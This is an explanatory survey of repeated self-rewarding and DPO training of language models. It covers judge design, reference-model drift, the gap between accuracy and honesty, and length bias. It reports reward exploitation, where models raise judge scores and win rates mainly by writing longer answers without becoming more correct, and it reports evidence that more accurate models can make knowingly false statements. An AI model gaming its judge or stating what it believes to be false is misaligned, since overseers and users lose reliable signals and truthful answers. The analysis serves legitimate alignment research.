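# Honesty and reward exploitation when language models are trained over many rounds on their own or another model's judgements

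## How does training on a model's own judgements work, round by round?

A pre-trained language model mostly continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example answers. In preference training, they train it to favor whichever of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. People used to make these comparisons, but human comparisons are expensive, and a model that learns from them may inherit the limits of the people who made them. Researchers therefore began to use language models to compare the answers.

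In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write several answers to each prompt, score them, and learn from its own scores. The improved model then repeated the process in the next round. Later work has mostly tried this method or a close variant on small or mid-sized open models, for a few rounds.

Papers use different words for the same parts, so this section uses the following terms. The *policy* is the model being trained, in its role as the writer of answers. The *judge* is whatever scores or compares those answers, either a language model with a marking prompt or a *reward model*, a separate network trained on preferences to output a score for any answer. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A *round*, which many papers call an "iteration", is one cycle of writing answers, judging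 them and training on the result. *Reward exploitation*, or reward hacking, means that the policy's scores rise while the quality they are meant to measure does not. To detect it, researchers need an *outside measure*, a check that plays no part in training, such as a test with known answers or human ratings.

### The DPO loss

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps after supervised fine-tuning. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons. Then they use reinforcement learning to make the policy write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO for short, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. For one pair the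 loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer ("w" for winning) and $y_l$ the rejected ("l" for losing). The term $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, as it stands at that moment, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that does not change while the policy learns. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer picks.

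For each answer, the loss uses $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to write it than the reference is. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward, since it behaves like a reward model's score without anyone having to build a reward model. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises above the rejected answer's.

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero. A pair's weight in the update is $\sigma$ applied to the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen one's, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, and training has made the chosen answer 22,000 times more likely and the rejected one 22,000 times less likely. Over an answer of 500 tokens (the word-pieces in which a model writes), that is a change of about 2 per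 cent per token. The implicit rewards now differ by 2, and the pair's weight has dropped to 0.12. With $\beta = 1$, the weight would have dropped that far after a tenth of the change in log-probability, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference before a pair's weight falls to a given level.

The loss has no term for the content of the answers and relies on the label alone to determine which is better, so a wrong label initially affects the policy as strongly as a right one. Later, a wrong label can have a stronger effect, because a pair's weight grows the more its label disagrees with the ranking the policy has already learned. The loss also ignores how strongly the judge preferred one answer, so narrow and decisive preferences produce the same kind of pair.

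### The reference model, and what happens when it moves

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the policy close to a reference policy. First, a reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, so a policy that moves too far from the reference produces answers whose scores are unreliable. Second, without the constraint, a policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy itself writes.

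The penalty also fixes where training ends up. For a judge with reward $r$, the best policy under the constraint is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

so it is the reference with its probabilities tilted toward high-reward answers, and $\beta$ sets how steep the tilt is.

In a single round, the reference model is normally the supervised model from which training starts. With repeated rounds, developers must also choose whether to update the reference. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes the options. Developers can keep the starting model as the reference throughout, so that every round searches the same neighbourhood around it. Or they can use each round's policy as the reference for the next, which limits how far the model moves in each round but lets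 its total distance from the starting model grow. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a proposal for steadier repeated training, describes the moving reference as the typical choice.

The formula above makes the difference plain. Feed each round's result back in as the next reference, and after $T$ rounds the policy is the starting model tilted by the sum of all the rewards:

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_T(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

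Suppose the starting model writes answers A and B equally often, and the judge's reward for A exceeds its reward for B by exactly $\beta$. After one round the policy writes A 73 per cent of the time. If the reference stays at the starting model and the judge does not change, further rounds have the same optimum, so A stays at 73 per cent. If the reference moves to the latest policy after each round, A reaches 88 per cent after the second round and 95 per cent after the third, even though each round stays within its limit. These figures assume that every round reaches its optimum. Real rounds train on a few thousand pairs and stop well short of it, so the exact percentages will differ, but A's share still rises as the reference moves. Random errors by the judge partly cancel over the rounds, while an error it makes every time accumulates.

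A moving reference can work well when the reward is sound. Xiong and colleagues trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model from Google, for three rounds on mathematics problems, using a variant of DPO adapted to a model that can call a Python interpreter. On GSM8K, a test set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 77.5 per cent to 83.9 with the moving reference and 79.9 with the fixed one. On the harder MATH set, it rose from 46.1 per cent to 51.2 with the moving reference and 48.0 with the fixed one. But the reward came from checking the final answer against the known solution, so the moving reference gave the model more freedom to pursue correct answers. These results don't justify expecting the same from a judge that works without the solution.

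*TPMM-DPO* warns that if noisy preferences bias the policy in one round, and that policy becomes the next round's reference, its bias enters the next objective. An experiment in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) bears on how much it matters to carry the model forward, though it involved no judge. The chosen answers came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When every cycle restarted from the initial Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used it as the reference, the two personality traits tested (one of them misanthropy) did not grow stronger over the cycles.

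Other researchers have tried intermediate rules for replacing the reference. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that if the reference stays fixed while the policy moves away from it, the probability ratios in the loss become very large and the gradients noisy. Its rule replaces the reference once the KL divergence passes a threshold. *ATLAS* (2026) accepts a new reference only if a score has improved by a set amount and the divergence is still within a budget, so large drift prevents an update rather than triggering one. Both rules measure drift from the current reference, so neither limits the distance from the model that training began with.

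### One round of Self-Rewarding

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published their method in January 2024. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers.

The first set held 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers, to teach the model to follow instructions. The other held 1,630 examples of marking. Open Assistant has rankings but no written verdicts, so the researchers had a model fine-tuned on the first set write justifications and scores. They kept those whose order agreed with the human ranking, and threw out some examples with the commonest score because so many answers were getting a 4. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets together produced a model they call $M_1$. Then the loop began:

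1. A separate fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. $M_1$ writes four answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. $M_1$ marks each answer out of 5, three times over, and the three marks are averaged because they vary from one attempt to the next.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the two scores tie, the researchers drop the prompt.
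5. DPO on the resulting 3,964 pairs turns $M_1$ into $M_2$.

$M_2$ then wrote and marked its own answers, and training on 6,942 pairs from that pass produced $M_3$. The paper counts three iterations, but the first is supervised training, so the model learned from its own marks in two rounds. Each round started from the previous round's model. The main text does not specify the reference model. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, it is the model that wrote the answers, which here would also be the previous round's model.

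The marking prompt awards points one at a time:

- one if the answer is relevant and gives some information, even incomplete;
- another if it deals with a substantial part of the question;
- a third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way;
- a fourth if it is clearly an AI assistant's answer, direct, comprehensive and well organised;
- a fifth if it fits the question impeccably, with nothing extraneous, and shows expert knowledge and insight.

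None of the five criteria requires the answer to be true. A fluent, well-ordered reply that gives the wrong deadline for a tax return can meet all of them. A judge that notices the wrong date may well withhold the point for usefulness or for expert knowledge, so accuracy can still affect the score. How often this happens depends on what the judge knows and how much weight it gives that knowledge. The prompt tells the model to use web search knowledge, but the paper notes that the model cannot search the web.

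The wording of the judge's prompt greatly affects its judgements. The researchers compared their additive rubric with an earlier five-point prompt that described each score as a level of quality. The same model ordered pairs of answers as human rankers had 65.1 per cent of the time with the additive rubric, and 26.6 per cent of the time with the earlier prompt. The researchers tuned the judge to match these human rankings.

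Steps 3 and 4 turn rather weak evidence into hard labels. An average of three whole-number marks moves in steps of a third, so if the best of four answers averages 4.33 and the worst 4.00, they differ by a single point in one marking. DPO treats that pair the same as a pair scored 5 and 1.

The researchers also had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts to decide when to stop each stretch of training, so the loop was not entirely self-contained. Yuan and colleagues reported gains in each iteration, called their results preliminary, and listed reward hacking among the things they had yet to examine.

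### Who does the judging

Self-Rewarding is one of three ways to arrange the marking, and results from one do not carry over to the others without an argument.

With a *fixed judge*, only the policy changes. Yuan and colleagues took their training scheme from this setting. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023), Xu, Lee and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences. The improved model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, an existing reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. This method, which they called Iterative DPO, raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2 to 53.6 per cent, as judged by a language model. Both training passes began from the same supervised model, the first using only the human preferences and the second adding the new pairs, so the name "Iterative DPO" covers designs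 that differ considerably in how much drift they allow. The judge can also be a stronger outside language model, as in some methods listed in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A fixed judge has fixed blind spots, which training can exploit in every round, but scores from different rounds are on the same scale.

A *self-judge* is the same model as the policy, so training on answers also changes the weights that do the marking, even if no one meant to change the marking. Self-Rewarding added no new marking examples after the seed set, and it attributes the improvement in the model's marking to the model getting better at following instructions in general. The marking scale also shifts, because each round has a different judge. If $M_1$ gives an average mark of 4.0 and $M_2$ gives 4.2, the difference could reflect better answers or softer marking.

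In the remaining arrangement, developers also train the judge. They might collect fresh human comparisons each round and update a separate reward model, or take two verdicts on the same answer, decide which verdict is better, and train the model on that pair too. This addresses the judge's mistakes directly, but raises the question of who decides which verdict is better.

Some methods use no judge. Xiao and colleagues describe SPIN, which always treats a human-written answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected. It needs a human answer for every prompt, and Yuan and colleagues point out that it stops providing a useful training signal once the model writes as well as the people did.

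### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

The Suez Canal opened in 1869. If a model keeps answering 1869 when asked several times in neutral words, it is fair to treat that as its belief. A user drafting a museum label then asks the model to confirm that the date was 1859, and it does. The model is being dishonest, because its statement contradicts its accurate belief. A second model that answers 1859 every time (digging began that year) and tells the user so is wrong but honest. A third model gives a different year each time, then tells the user "1869" without expressing any doubt. A benchmark would mark that answer correct, but hiding its uncertainty is also a failure of honesty.

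Accuracy is how well a model's beliefs match the facts, truthfulness is how well its statements match the facts, and honesty is how well its statements match its beliefs and the confidence it has reason to have in them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy from honesty by putting a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, then asking it about the same fact neutrally and comparing the answers. Across 27 models, those with more training compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The study compared finished models rather than successive rounds of one model, and its test counts only outright false statements, so a model that hides its doubts can pass. The result is still good evidence that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. In most papers on repeated training,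 "accuracy" means the share of final answers that match a key, which is closer to truthfulness on a narrow set of questions.

A judge's score measures none of the three directly. The judges described above, apart from Xiong and colleagues' answer check, are *reference-free*: they are given the question and the answer but no correct answer to compare with. (The "reference" here is an answer key, not the reference model in the DPO loss.) Such a judge can check truth only against its own knowledge, so when the judge and the policy are the same model, a false belief that produced an answer can also lead the judge to approve it. On honesty, a self-judge is better placed than any outsider to tell whether an answer departs from what the model would say if asked neutrally, because it has the same weights as the writer. But the Self-Rewarding rubric does not include that question.

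Researchers can measure how far a judge's verdicts differ from the facts when they have an answer key. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80, of which 55 are correct and 25 are wrong. The *judge–truth gap* is the share accepted minus the share correct, here 20 percentage points. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 25 out of 40, or 62.5 per cent. Even an answer key can miss faulty reasoning. Xiong and colleagues noticed that their model could memorise a final answer and print it after faulty reasoning, so they deleted solutions that gave the right number even though the code had failed.

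## Did the gains of the first self-rewarding runs show up outside the judge's scores?

The gains showed up when GPT-4 or the researchers compared the models' answers, but most scores on tests with an answer key fell from one round to the next.

### What GPT-4 and the researchers preferred

Yuan and colleagues tested their three versions of Llama 2 70B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. $M_1$, which had only supervised training, won 9.94 per cent of the comparisons, $M_2$ won 15.38 per cent and $M_3$ won 20.44 per cent. Meta's chat version of the same model, which was trained on far more human preference data, won 13.87 per cent. GPT-4 also compared the three models with each other on 256 other prompts. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed. $M_2$ beat $M_1$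 on 55.5 per cent of prompts and lost on 11.7 per cent, and $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7 per cent and lost on 12.5 per cent.

GPT-4's comparisons are an outside measure, since GPT-4 played no part in the training, but a weak one. GPT-4 is also a language model and may favor the same kinds of answers as the self-judge. The answers also grew longer each round, which can raise a win rate even if they don't otherwise improve. Claude 2 chose when each stretch of training should stop, using the same comparison prompt that GPT-4 used on the 256 prompts, so training stopped at checkpoints that a language model preferred under that prompt.

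The researchers also checked the model's marking against held-out human rankings from the Open Assistant data. The model put pairs of answers in the human order 65.1 per cent of the time before it had seen any marking examples, 78.7 per cent at $M_1$, 80.4 at $M_2$ and 81.7 at $M_3$. So the human-filtered seed examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0.

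Top marks were a poorer guide to people's rankings. Of the answers that $M_3$ scored 5 out of 5, 43.2 per cent were the ones people had ranked highest for their prompt. Each prompt had 2.85 ranked answers on average, so an answer picked at random would come top about 35 per cent of the time. This matters because the loop takes its chosen answers from the top of the marking scale.

For the human check, the researchers randomly chose 50 of the 256 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the answer from a baseline model, fine-tuned only on the instruction data, separately with the answers from $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$. Three of the authors judged every pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority decided. Each successive model had a larger advantage over the baseline, in line with GPT-4's verdicts.

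That makes the gains unlikely to be only a quirk of GPT-4. But with 50 prompts, a win share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points. The authors were also judging which answer was better overall, and a reader can prefer the fuller and tidier of two answers without noticing a wrong date in it.

### What the answer keys showed

Yuan and colleagues also ran nine standard tests that need no judge. Besides GSM8K, the tests include Natural Questions, which asks for short facts, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The other six are multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

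| Test | Llama 2 70B, untuned | Baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.30 | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| GSM8K | 56.80 | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.40 | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.20 | 76.49 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 |
| SIQA | 50.70 | 51.48 | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 |
| PIQA | 82.80 | 82.59 | 82.92 | 81.94 | 80.79 |
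| HellaSwag | 85.30 | 85.17 | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 |
| MMLU | 68.90 | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 60.20 | 57.80 | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 |

Seven of the nine scores fell in both rounds from $M_1$ to $M_3$, the comparison that shows the effect of repeated training. MMLU stayed flat and OpenBookQA rose slightly. On Natural Questions, $M_3$ gave about a tenth fewer correct answers than $M_1$. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* concludes that the models "mostly tend to maintain performance" compared with untuned Llama 2 and the baseline. That is fair for some tests, since $M_3$ still beats both on GSM8K and beats untuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions.

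Yuan and colleagues offer some innocent explanations. The training prompts had little to do with these tests, and OpenAI had earlier seen similar losses when it trained a model on human preferences. On most of the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also took the option the model rated most probable, which is far from the behaviour being trained. That last point can't explain the results on GSM8K or Natural Questions, where an answer has to match the key exactly, though a model that has learned to elaborate may lose marks there for its wording.

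There was also only one run. The fourteen falls all come from the same two training steps, so they are much weaker evidence than fourteen independent results would be. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so a drop of 2.6 points on it could be chance. I think the falls are still consistent enough to suggest a small real loss, but the safer conclusion is that the win rate doubled without any gain in correctness.

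### Later runs on other models

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model. When they started from the pre-trained model with light supervised fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose only from 6.35 to 7.22 per cent, and GSM8K accuracy only from 35.41 to 35.63 per cent.

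When the researchers started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 16.14 to 28.44 per cent, a bigger gain than Llama 2 70B had made. But the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for the advantage of longer answers, rose from 23.52 to 26.74 per cent in the first round and then fell to 24.01. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU barely changed, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a small learning rate and unrelated training prompts.

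The judges were also tested on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for which the better answer is known. Leaving out ties, the weaker model picked the better answer about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and the instruction-tuned model did so about 60 per cent of the time, so a policy can't learn much from their labels.

A larger rerun in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had better results. It tested four rounds of plain Self-Rewarding on five models, with GPT-4o as the outside judge. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate rose from 5.96 to 19.69 per cent, and its length-controlled win rate from 8.73 to 19.92. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate doubled from 12.72 to 25.48, where Zhou and colleagues had found no lasting gain. The two teams' set-ups differ in several ways, but one possible cause is the seed marking examples. Wang and colleagues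 used GPT-4o to mark them and kept only those whose order agreed with the existing ranking. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, barely improved.

The Llama-3.1-8B run did not repeat the falls of 2024 on tests with answer keys. Over the four rounds, accuracy rose from 53.0 to 55.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 53.1 to 53.8 on ARC-Challenge. On HumanEval, which runs the model's code against unit tests, it rose from 22.0 to 23.8, or about three more problems solved out of 164. So repeated self-judging does not always reduce accuracy. But the win rate more than tripled, while scores on these three tests rose by two points or less.

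*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that repetition should help weak starting models in particular. A single update from a poor starting model fails with probability at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is larger for a worse starting model and $n$ is the number of samples. The influence of $\kappa_0$ fades over further rounds. However, the reward in this analysis is the model's own log-probability, and the early rounds do not fit any outside preference. The result is about whether training settles down, and a model can settle on wrong answers.

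Not every run keeps improving. In *TPMM-DPO*, plain iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7 against GPT-4.1-nano in the second round and dropped to 23.4 in the third. The third-round rate was 31.6 when the reference model was a simple average of the earlier models, and 38.8 when the average used learned weights. The choice of reference model may therefore explain some of the decline.

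### Repetition when the marking is correct

A falling score after several rounds could come from the judge's mistakes or from repeated training itself. An experiment in *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) helps separate these causes because its reward was based on known correct answers.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions, GSM8K, the harder MATH set and short Python programs. Each run began with supervised training on the supplied solutions. In every later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to each training problem, and the researchers used the answer key to sort them into correct and wrong. One method fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, another used DPO on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and a third alternated between the two.

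All three methods raised accuracy. On GSM8K, the best method took Mistral-7B from 61.79 to 72.78 per cent and Llama-2-7B from 41.6 to 53.91. The gains were smaller on MATH, where Mistral-7B went from 11.56 to 17.58 per cent, and on Python programming, where it went from 35.2 to 37.0. After four or five rounds, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly.

Wu and colleagues then examined the extra correct answers, using Mistral-7B. They collected the problems that a later model solved and the first model had missed, and found that the first model could solve nearly all of them when given up to 64 tries at each. They concluded that training had mostly taught the model to give answers it could already produce. This is weak evidence for the common-sense questions, since each has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. It is stronger for GSM8K, where the answers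 are numbers and lucky guesses are rare.

Meanwhile the answers became more alike under all three methods. This held for both correct and incorrect answers, whether the researchers counted distinct phrases, compared meanings or counted distinct equations.

To test the models on unfamiliar problems, Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on the algebra part of MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell under supervised fine-tuning and under the alternating method. It rose under DPO, but the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened, which they describe as progress on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. They measure the gap as the difference between the two accuracies divided by the accuracy on the easiest level. This doesn't quite establish their claim, because the measure can rise even when the model improves on both levels. For example, if accuracy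 went from 50 to 60 per cent on the easiest level and from 10 to 11 per cent on the hardest, the measure would rise from 0.80 to 0.82.

In a five-round run of the alternating method on Llama 2 70B, GSM8K accuracy declined after the fourth round and diversity fell, as in the smaller model, even with a perfect marker. Accuracy on the unfamiliar MATH problems improved, though it had fallen in the smaller model.

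### Why the pairs teach less each round

Self-Rewarding depends on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. When Yuan and colleagues left out the rejected answers and fine-tuned only on 11,254 answers that had scored 5 out of 5, the resulting model won 29 per cent of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30 per cent. If the model learns from that contrast, a loss of variety in its answers is a problem for the method itself.

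As the policy improves, its worst answer improves along with its best. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the two in Llama-3.1-8B, using the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, to score the chosen and rejected answers of every round. Over the rounds of plain Self-Rewarding, the gap in scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers grew more similar.

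The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each pair changes the model's parameters $\theta$, explains why this matters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ is the pair's weight, which starts at 0.5 in every round, whatever the answers are. The last bracket is the change that would make the chosen answer more likely, minus the change that would do the same for the rejected answer. If the answers are near-paraphrases, the two changes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket's size is at most a constant times the distance between the model's representations of the two answers, so it goes to zero as that distance does.

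They call the outcome a collapse of training, which is stronger than their results support. The constant in the proof depends on the pair, and plain Self-Rewarding raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate in all four rounds, though the gain fell from 9.75 points in the first two rounds to 3.98 in the last two.

Convergence also makes the labels less reliable. Suppose the judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. If the true gap between two answers is 1.8 points, the judge orders them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.2 points, that falls to 61 per cent. Any constant bias in the judge, such as one towards confident phrasing, then determines the order of more pairs.

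In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) blame the fading gains of 7-billion-parameter models on this kind of forced choice between answers of similar quality. Their method compares the current model's ranking with that of the previous round's model and softens the labels when the two disagree.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tests an extreme case, training a model on GSM8K questions it already answers correctly. DPO on pairs chosen by a strong judge raised accuracy by 7.7 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for pairs chosen by the model itself. Random pairs lowered it by 0.1 per cent. The model's own ranking of the answers had a slightly negative correlation with the strong judge's (−0.2). When training used the whole ranking instead of only the best and worst answers, the self-judged model ended well below its starting accuracy. The answers therefore still differed in useful ways,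 but the model ranked them poorly.

### Pairing new answers with old ones

The remedy in *Temporal Self-Rewarding* is to take the two halves of a pair from different stages of training. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the initial supervised model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
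2. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model scores. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same. The current model then trains on the revised pairs and becomes the next round's model.

Each round trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of the plain one. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.44 per cent with this method and 19.69 with the plain one, and a length-controlled win rate of 27.94 against 19.92. The gains were smaller on tests with an answer key, with scores of 56.3 per cent against 55.0 on GSM8K and 26.2 against 23.8 on HumanEval. Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers, since four rounds without the future model reached a win rate of 29.06 per cent.

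The advantage varied a good deal with the model. For Llama-3.1-70B, the win rate was 33.66 per cent against 32.91 per cent. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 8.20 per cent against 3.42 per cent, but the length-controlled rates were 3.41 and 3.37 per cent, so length could explain almost all of the smaller model's gain.

Pairing new answers with old ones keeps the two sides distinguishable, but the current model still judges which is better. The pairs may also teach the policy to avoid features of the initial model's style, whether or not they are truthful. Changing the judge also had a large effect on the win rate. With Auto-J 13B, an open model built for evaluating answers, in place of the self-judge, plain Self-Rewarding reached 28.94 per cent in its fourth round, nearly level with the remedy. Its length-controlled win rate in that round was 19.59 per cent, about the same as with the self-judge.

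## Why do answers get longer each round?

In the first Self-Rewarding run, answers to the AlpacaEval prompts averaged 1,092 characters for $M_1$, 1,552 for $M_2$ and 2,552 for $M_3$. The answers more than doubled in length while the win rate doubled, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that the extra length may explain part of the gain.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter open model, for three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model as the judge. Its answers grew from an average of 1,376 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. One of the verbose answers they printed explains why the moon is visible during the day in a numbered list, with separate entries on the moon's phases, contrast, atmospheric scattering and viewing angle.

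### How a small bias grows

People who compare answers choose the longer one slightly more often. In two sets of human comparisons, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*) found that chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in assistant dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in Reddit summaries. But when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on this data with ordinary DPO, its answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

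They traced the overshoot to DPO's implicit reward, which had little relation to length on answers in the training data. On answers the trained policy wrote, however, length alone explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in the reward. The bias therefore appeared mainly on answers unlike those in the training data, and repeated training scores such answers in every round.

The older method, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, has the same problem. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, training lengthened the answers from 100 tokens to 230. They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. Only 2 per cent of the rise in reward came from higher rewards at a given length, and the rest came from answers getting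 longer. The share from higher rewards at a given length was 27 per cent on a set of dialogues and 53 per cent on technical questions, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length, with the highest score at a target number of tokens. On the WebGPT dataset, the policy trained with this formula won 56 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 58 per cent for the policy trained with the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favored longer answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. The policy's answers averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 and won just 48 per cent. Training on length alone had evidently changed something else about the answers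 too.

These studies trained the policy once. With repeated rounds, the bias compounds:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and they differ in length.
2. The judge tends to give longer answers slightly higher scores, so the chosen answer is usually longer than the rejected one.
3. DPO makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. The pairs differ in many ways, but most of them differ in length in the same direction, so the policy learns to write more.
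4. The next round's answers come from this wordier policy, and the judge again favors the longest among them.

The Self-Rewarding marking prompt may contribute to the second step, since a complete but padded answer can still score 4 out of 5.

The formula for the best policy under a KL constraint shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose the judge's reward rises by $\lambda$ for each extra token, the rest of the reward has nothing to do with length, and the reference model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The average length after one round is then

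$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{\lambda s^2}{\beta}$$

Suppose answers average 250 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, $\beta = 0.1$, and 100 extra tokens add only 0.05 to the reward. The average rises by 50 tokens, to 300. With a fixed reference it stops there, but if the reference is updated each round, it rises by another 50 every time. If answers also vary more in length as they get longer, so that the standard deviation stays at 40 per cent of the mean, the average grows faster each round, reaching 300 tokens after the first, 372 after the second and 483 after the third.

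The numbers are only illustrative, but the formula predicts longer answers for smaller $\beta$, as Park and colleagues found at values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The Self-Rewarding answers also grew by 460 characters in the first round of self-training and by 1,000 in the second, but the second round used nearly twice as many preference pairs, which could also account for the difference.

### What the length-controlled win rate corrects

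The language models that judge benchmarks often favor longer answers too. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Preview's ordinary answers with those it gave when prompted to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary ones, and the detailed answers won 64.3 per cent.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on each model:

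$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s_d}\right) + \psi_m\gamma_x\right)$$

The term $\theta_m$ is the model's general strength against the baseline model. The middle term is the effect of length, where $\text{len}_m$ and $\text{len}_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_m$ sets how much that difference influences the verdicts on this model. $\tanh$ flattens out for large differences, on the assumption that each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The last term adjusts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of the prompt. Dubois and colleagues get the length-controlled win rate by deleting the length term and averaging the predictions over the 805 prompts.

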